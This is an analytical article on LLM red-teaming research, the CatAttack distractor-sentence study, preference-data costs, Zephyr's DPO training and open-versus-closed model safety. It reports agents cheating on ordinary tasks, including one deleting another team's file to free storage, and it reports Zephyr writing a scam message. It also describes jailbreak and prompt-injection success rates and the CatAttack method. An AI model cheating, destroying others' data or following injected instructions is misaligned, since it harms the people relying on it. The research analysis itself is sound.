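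Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identified 107 red-teaming datasets and code repositories while recruiting for their interviews. Universities produced 73 of them, including 34 in partnership with industry, and companies alone produced 19.

Many of these datasets overlap. Ten of the 22 people interviewed had reused existing data, often along with its definitions of harm. One complained that BeaverTails, a set of about 30,000 questions and answers, mostly described the same harmful acts in different words. Nineteen tested only single prompts, although a model that refuses a direct request may comply if the request's purpose is hidden over several turns. Anthropic's 2022 conversations were more realistic in this respect than much of the later work. One interviewee called the range of possible attacks "kind of a moving target". None of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with experts outside computer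 science.

Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so companies may be doing better in private. According to one interview, OpenAI cut off a laboratory's access after its red-teaming work broke the company's terms of use. Open-weight models have an advantage here, because researchers who run their own copy can't lose access this way.

### CatAttack

Rajani returned to the subject at Collinear with *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), a study by Collinear, ServiceNow and Stanford on which she is the last of eight authors. It tests whether adding an irrelevant sentence to a maths question can make a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem step by step, give a wrong answer. The added sentences are in plain English, like red-teaming prompts, but each can be added to any question, like the gibberish in an adversarial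 attack.

To find them, the researchers had GPT-4o add text to maths problems without changing the original wording. A cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, tried to solve each altered problem, and a model judge checked its answer. If the answer was right, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times. DeepSeek V3 could normally solve 1,618 of the problems, but it got 574 of these wrong once they were altered. The stronger DeepSeek R1 also got only 114 of those 574 altered problems wrong. The researchers then checked the successful attacks by hand, since 40% had changed the meaning of the problem, and picked out three sentences that could follow any question.

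They tried these on 225 new problems with R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's output. This table gives the error rate as a multiple of the normal rate, with the sentences in the order in which the paper numbers them:

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| A remark that cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
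| A question asking if the answer might be around 175 | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* reported that phrases like the one about cats tripled error rates. According to the paper's abstract, the cat sentence more than doubled them. In the paper's table, however, that sentence has no effect on R1, and the tripling comes from counting an error after any of the three sentences.

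That count gives the model three chances to fail. R1's normal error rate was 1.5%, so three independent attempts would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time (1 − (1 − 0.015)³), close to the reported 4.5%. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives about 8.2%, and the reported figure is 8.0%. If the normal rates are for single attempts, the combined figures are about what chance would produce. The results for individual sentences are better evidence, but R1's normal rate of 1.5% amounts to only three or four errors in 225 problems.

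The question about 175 is also more of a misleading hint than a distraction. In one geometry problem, R1 normally gave the correct answer, 61. With the hint, it wrote seven times as much, failed to find a solution and answered 175.

The researchers later tested more models on 1,000 school maths problems. According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's*, some became up to 700% more likely to make a mistake. Telling models to ignore unrelated statements helped. Training on known sentences made some models more robust, but new sentences still caused errors. This supports the objection that a model can learn to resist published attacks without becoming robust in general.

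Newer studies confirm that irrelevant text can mislead models, especially when it resembles the problem. In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models scored 14 to 20 percentage points lower when maths problems included irrelevant details, such as quantities belonging to someone else in the story. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a small reasoning model gave irrelevant text more weight when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, though this doesn't prove that the extra weight caused the errors.

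Unrelated text has a less obvious effect. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put thousands of made-up words before benchmark questions, with the models' reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. For each question i, they measured Δᵢ, the change in the model's chance of answering correctly, and compared two averages over all N questions:

average change = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

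instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

Gains and losses cancel out in the change in average accuracy but not in instability. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Grok 4.20's average accuracy rose by 0.1 points, while its instability was 5.4 points. Its accuracy fell by 21.4 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Different models failed on different questions, and the average correlation between models was zero.

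If harmful prompts work in the same way, which this study did not test, a list of one model's failures would be of little use to another model's developer. A method for finding failures would be more useful. Collinear AI released both when it published the *CatAttack* code, the sentences and the models' responses. Rajani's Hugging Face profile shows that she published the dataset herself, about a month after upvoting the 2023 post.

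## The cost of human preference data and how well open models can be aligned

Language models wrote the attacks for CatAttack, but at the start of 2023, when H4 began work on its chatbot, Rajani's team wanted people to write everything. She described that decision and its cost in her Stanford CS25 lecture, about a week after H4 released its Zephyr paper in October 2023.

Most of the instruction data then available was synthetic. For Self-Instruct, researchers wrote 175 example tasks and had a language model produce tens of thousands more. For CAMEL, a person supplied only an idea, such as building a bot to trade shares, and two models discussed it in the roles of user and assistant. Rajani saw the appeal of synthetic data, since "humans are inefficient and expensive", but she thought the quality of human writing was worth paying for.

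### What H4 bought

Earlier papers suggested that H4 would need tens of thousands of examples, but also that the benefit shrinks after a few thousand good ones. The team ran trials with Surge AI, Scale AI and Amazon to choose a supplier. Amazon's prompts averaged 54 tokens, though one ran to 1,036. Scale AI's were very short. Surge AI's averaged 104 tokens and never exceeded 500. H4 chose Surge AI to write its 10,000 demonstrations because its prompt lengths varied less and looked more like OpenAI's.

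H4 asked for American writers because OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to prefer them. The writers were aged 19 to 62, and their qualifications ranged from technical degrees to PhDs, with the PhDs mainly writing maths and code. Rajani told the students that a New York Times article had covered her work. The article describes well-educated people who write tailored examples for chatbots, and enormous teams of low-paid workers who prepare other training data. Some of these low-paid workers in India and Africa have labelled stop signs for driverless cars and signs of colon cancer. H4 was hiring from the well-educated group, which helps to explain the price.

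Preference data was harder to buy. H4's models answered 300 prompts, and the vendors' annotators rated the answers. Rajani disagreed with most of the ratings, so she had her own team rate about 100 examples, but they barely agreed with one another. The models were so poor that raters were often choosing arbitrarily between two bad answers, so better raters could not have fixed the problem.

For the main collection, H4 asked for more factual questions than it had in the demonstrations, because it is easier to tell which answer is right. It bought 20,000 dialogues averaging four turns, or about 80,000 prompts, each with two answers to compare. These and the 10,000 demonstrations together cost "about half a million". Rajani didn't give separate figures. The average across all 90,000 items is about $5.60, but writing a demonstration takes longer than comparing two answers, so each comparison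 probably cost less than that.

The results she showed for the demonstrations were disappointing. H4 fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 13B on all 10,000 demonstrations and compared it with one model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another trained on 500 long examples from Open Assistant. H4's model did slightly better on most academic benchmarks but worse on MT-Bench, the conversation test that GPT-4 grades. MT-Bench scores stopped rising after about 4,000 demonstrations, so H4 could probably have bought fewer than half as many. Rajani wondered if the prompts were too short, but varying their length made little difference except on one test of truthfulness.

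### Why comparisons add up

Comparing models with one another is expensive for a different reason. In the Hugging Face study that Rajani led, raters compared every pair of models on every prompt. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

4 models: 6 pairs × 327 prompts = 1,962 comparisons

5 models: 10 pairs × 327 prompts = 3,270 comparisons

Adding a fifth model to a set of four would increase the number of comparisons by two-thirds, and ten models would need 14,715. At $5.60 per comparison, evaluating four models would cost about $11,000 and five about $18,000.

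A team can avoid some of this growth, because Elo ratings don't require the same number of comparisons for every pair of models. It could compare a new model with only one or two models of similar strength and accept a less certain rating.

Developers have less room to save money on training data. According to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, models differ in how they write, and preference data is more reliable when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. H4's weekly cycle of rating and retraining provided such data, but it also meant the team had to keep buying new labels instead of reusing one set.

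### Preferences from GPT-4

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) built their next chatbot without human annotators. Rajani is the fourth of the paper's 14 authors. They started from Mistral 7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on UltraChat, 1.47 million conversations that GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated. The first version tended to begin replies with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team filtered out such replies and kept about 200,000 conversations.

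The preferences came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four models. GPT-4 had scored every answer for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. H4 used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, because always picking the worst would have made the choice too easy to learn from.

The last step was direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) needs neither the separate reward model of RLHF nor new answers from the chatbot. It starts from the assumption that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their rewards, r:

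P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The Elo formula has the same shape.

RLHF looks for a model that earns high rewards without moving too far from the model it started as, called the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the mathematical solution. If π(y|x) is the probability that the best such model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability, then

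π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

So the reward depends on how much more probable the new model makes an answer than the reference model did. Both answers have the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is then

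L = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

- x is the prompt.
- y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.
- π is now the model in training, and π_ref is an unchanging copy of the fine-tuned model.
- β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. H4 set it to 0.1.
- log is the natural logarithm.

Before training, the two models are identical. Both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training then makes the preferred answer four times as probable and the rejected answer a quarter as probable. The logarithms are now 1.386 and −1.386, so the number inside σ is 0.1 × 2.772, or 0.277. The implied chance that the preferred answer wins is 56.9%, and the loss falls to 0.564.

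Getting that chance to 90% would require the ratio of the two answers' probabilities to change by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Making each token of a 200-token answer about 12% more probable would be enough, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Tunstall and colleagues trained the model in two to four hours on 16 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Rajani guessed that this cost less than $50, which for a four-hour run would mean less than about 78 cents per chip per hour. At $2 an hour, the run would have cost $128, still far less than half a million dollars. Neither figure includes pretraining Mistral 7B, staff, failed experiments or the data. GPT-4 had already produced 256,000 ratings for UltraFeedback, and when a student asked what the two datasets had cost, Rajani said she didn't know. H4 didn't have to pay for them because other people had already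 done so and published the data.

### Zephyr's scores

The team compared Zephyr with larger models on MT-Bench and on AlpacaEval, which reports how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (% of wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 7.34 | 90.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 70 billion | 6.86 | 92.7 |
| WizardLM | 70 billion | 7.71 | – |
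| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | 7.94 | 89.4 |
| Claude 2 | undisclosed | 8.06 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 8.99 | 95.3 |

Rajani told the students that Zephyr "actually beat" ChatGPT. It did on AlpacaEval, but only by 1.2 points, less than the uncertainty in the difference (about 1.5). On MT-Bench it was 0.6 behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it was much worse at maths and coding than the closed models. The result was still impressive for such a small model. Llama 2 Chat had ten times as many parameters and was trained with a great deal of paid human feedback.

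It is less clear how much the preferences contributed. The model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench after supervised fine-tuning alone and 7.00 after one pass through the preference data (the final model was trained for three). On AlpacaEval, the same pass added only 0.4 points, well within the uncertainty. Tunstall and colleagues call this a large increase on both tests, but Rajani's description in the lecture, "only slightly better", is more accurate.

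The rejected answers did matter. When the team fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers alone, its MT-Bench score fell to 6.19.

### GPT-4 as teacher and judge

GPT-4 supplied the preferences used to train Zephyr and then graded the model, although Rajani's study had suggested that GPT-4 favours models trained on text like its own. Tunstall and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is GPT-4's biases as a judge. In the lecture, Rajani also warned that a chatbot might score 90% only because the judge had supplied its training data.

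The problem is worst for the abstract's headline result, that Zephyr surpassed Llama 2 Chat. Llama 2 Chat learned from human feedback, so a bias towards models trained on the output of stronger models would favour Zephyr over it. That bias would also help Vicuna and WizardLM, which had learned from such output too.

Part of the defence is that Zephyr also did well on tests with fixed answers, which need no judge. It scored 61.4 on MMLU, against 55.4 for Mistral's own chatbot, which was built on the same pretrained model, Mistral 7B. This shows that the training did little damage to the knowledge in Mistral 7B, but not that people would enjoy talking to Zephyr. GPT-4's overall ranking had also matched people's in Rajani's study, so its preferences had real value as training data. And because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with human feedback, Zephyr was indirectly trained on human preferences.

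Zephyr still depends on closed models. Rajani said that the terms attached to such synthetic data ruled out commercial use, which made these chatbots research tools. A developer who copies GPT-4's preferences will also copy some of its mistakes. Human data was therefore still worth collecting. In *Aligning Open Language Models*, a 2024 Stanford talk, Lambert said that almost all the open projects he was describing used synthetic data, and he called for more human data that anyone could use.

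Zephyr's results don't show whether GPT-4's preferences were better than the ones H4 had bought. The demonstration results came from Llama 2 13B, while Zephyr was built on Mistral 7B, and Rajani showed no scores for a chatbot trained on the 20,000 dialogues. Although the cost of human data is well documented, the benefit H4 got from it is not. Lambert writes in his book that the balance between human and AI preferences is unknown even for the latest models.

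### Can open models be aligned as well as closed ones?

In 2023, Rajani said that synthetic data could turn an ordinary language model into a chatbot as helpful and as good to talk to as ChatGPT. As evidence that open models were good enough for real work, she mentioned a company that had replaced GPT with Mistral's model for summarising, saved a lot of money and had no complaints from customers. She did not claim that open models matched GPT-4, and Zephyr's scores would not have supported that claim.

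Helpfulness now includes finishing a job honestly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was using. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% and Anthropic's two best models in 4.1%.

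But the two worst models, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%, were closed. The Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, which overlaps with the best open-weight result. The open-weight models came from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). On this test, the developer seems to matter more than whether the weights are open.

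Rajani has made no comparable claim about refusing harmful requests. Tunstall and colleagues say they did not consider safety. When they asked Zephyr for a scam text message, it wrote one that promised a free iPhone in return for bank details, then added that the message was for educational purposes. They thought that including red-teaming examples in the DPO data would probably help. Zephyr's weakness came from what H4 chose to train for rather than from its open weights, since a developer of an open model can make a refusal the preferred answer to a harmful request.

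Current open-weight models can still be much easier to misuse than closed ones. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, the closed GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4% succeeding. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have about a 3% chance of breaking Terra and about a 70% chance of breaking Nemotron.

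The gap is wider for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that open models did clearly worse than closed ones. The chance of being hijacked over 15 attacks was 94.3% for Nemotron and 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures compare products, so they can't isolate the effect of releasing the weights. The companies have different budgets and priorities, and a closed model's score may partly reflect filters its developer runs around it. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private, which protects the scores but gives small developers less to work with than the shared data Rajani wanted would.

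The hardest comparison is of safeguards that last after release. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, separates measures inside the model from those at deployment. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data and train the model to refuse. After deployment, they can monitor requests and control who has access. When people run downloaded weights on their own machines, the developer can no longer do either, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Filtering should be harder to undo, because someone would have to supply the missing knowledge.

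Rajani has not claimed that an open-weight model's safeguards would survive retraining. She came closest when a student worried that publishing successful attacks would help attackers. She answered that developers should secure their own model against the attacks before sharing them. That works for a company that runs the only copy of its model. A developer who has released the weights can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the copies they already downloaded, and the published attacks will still work on those copies.
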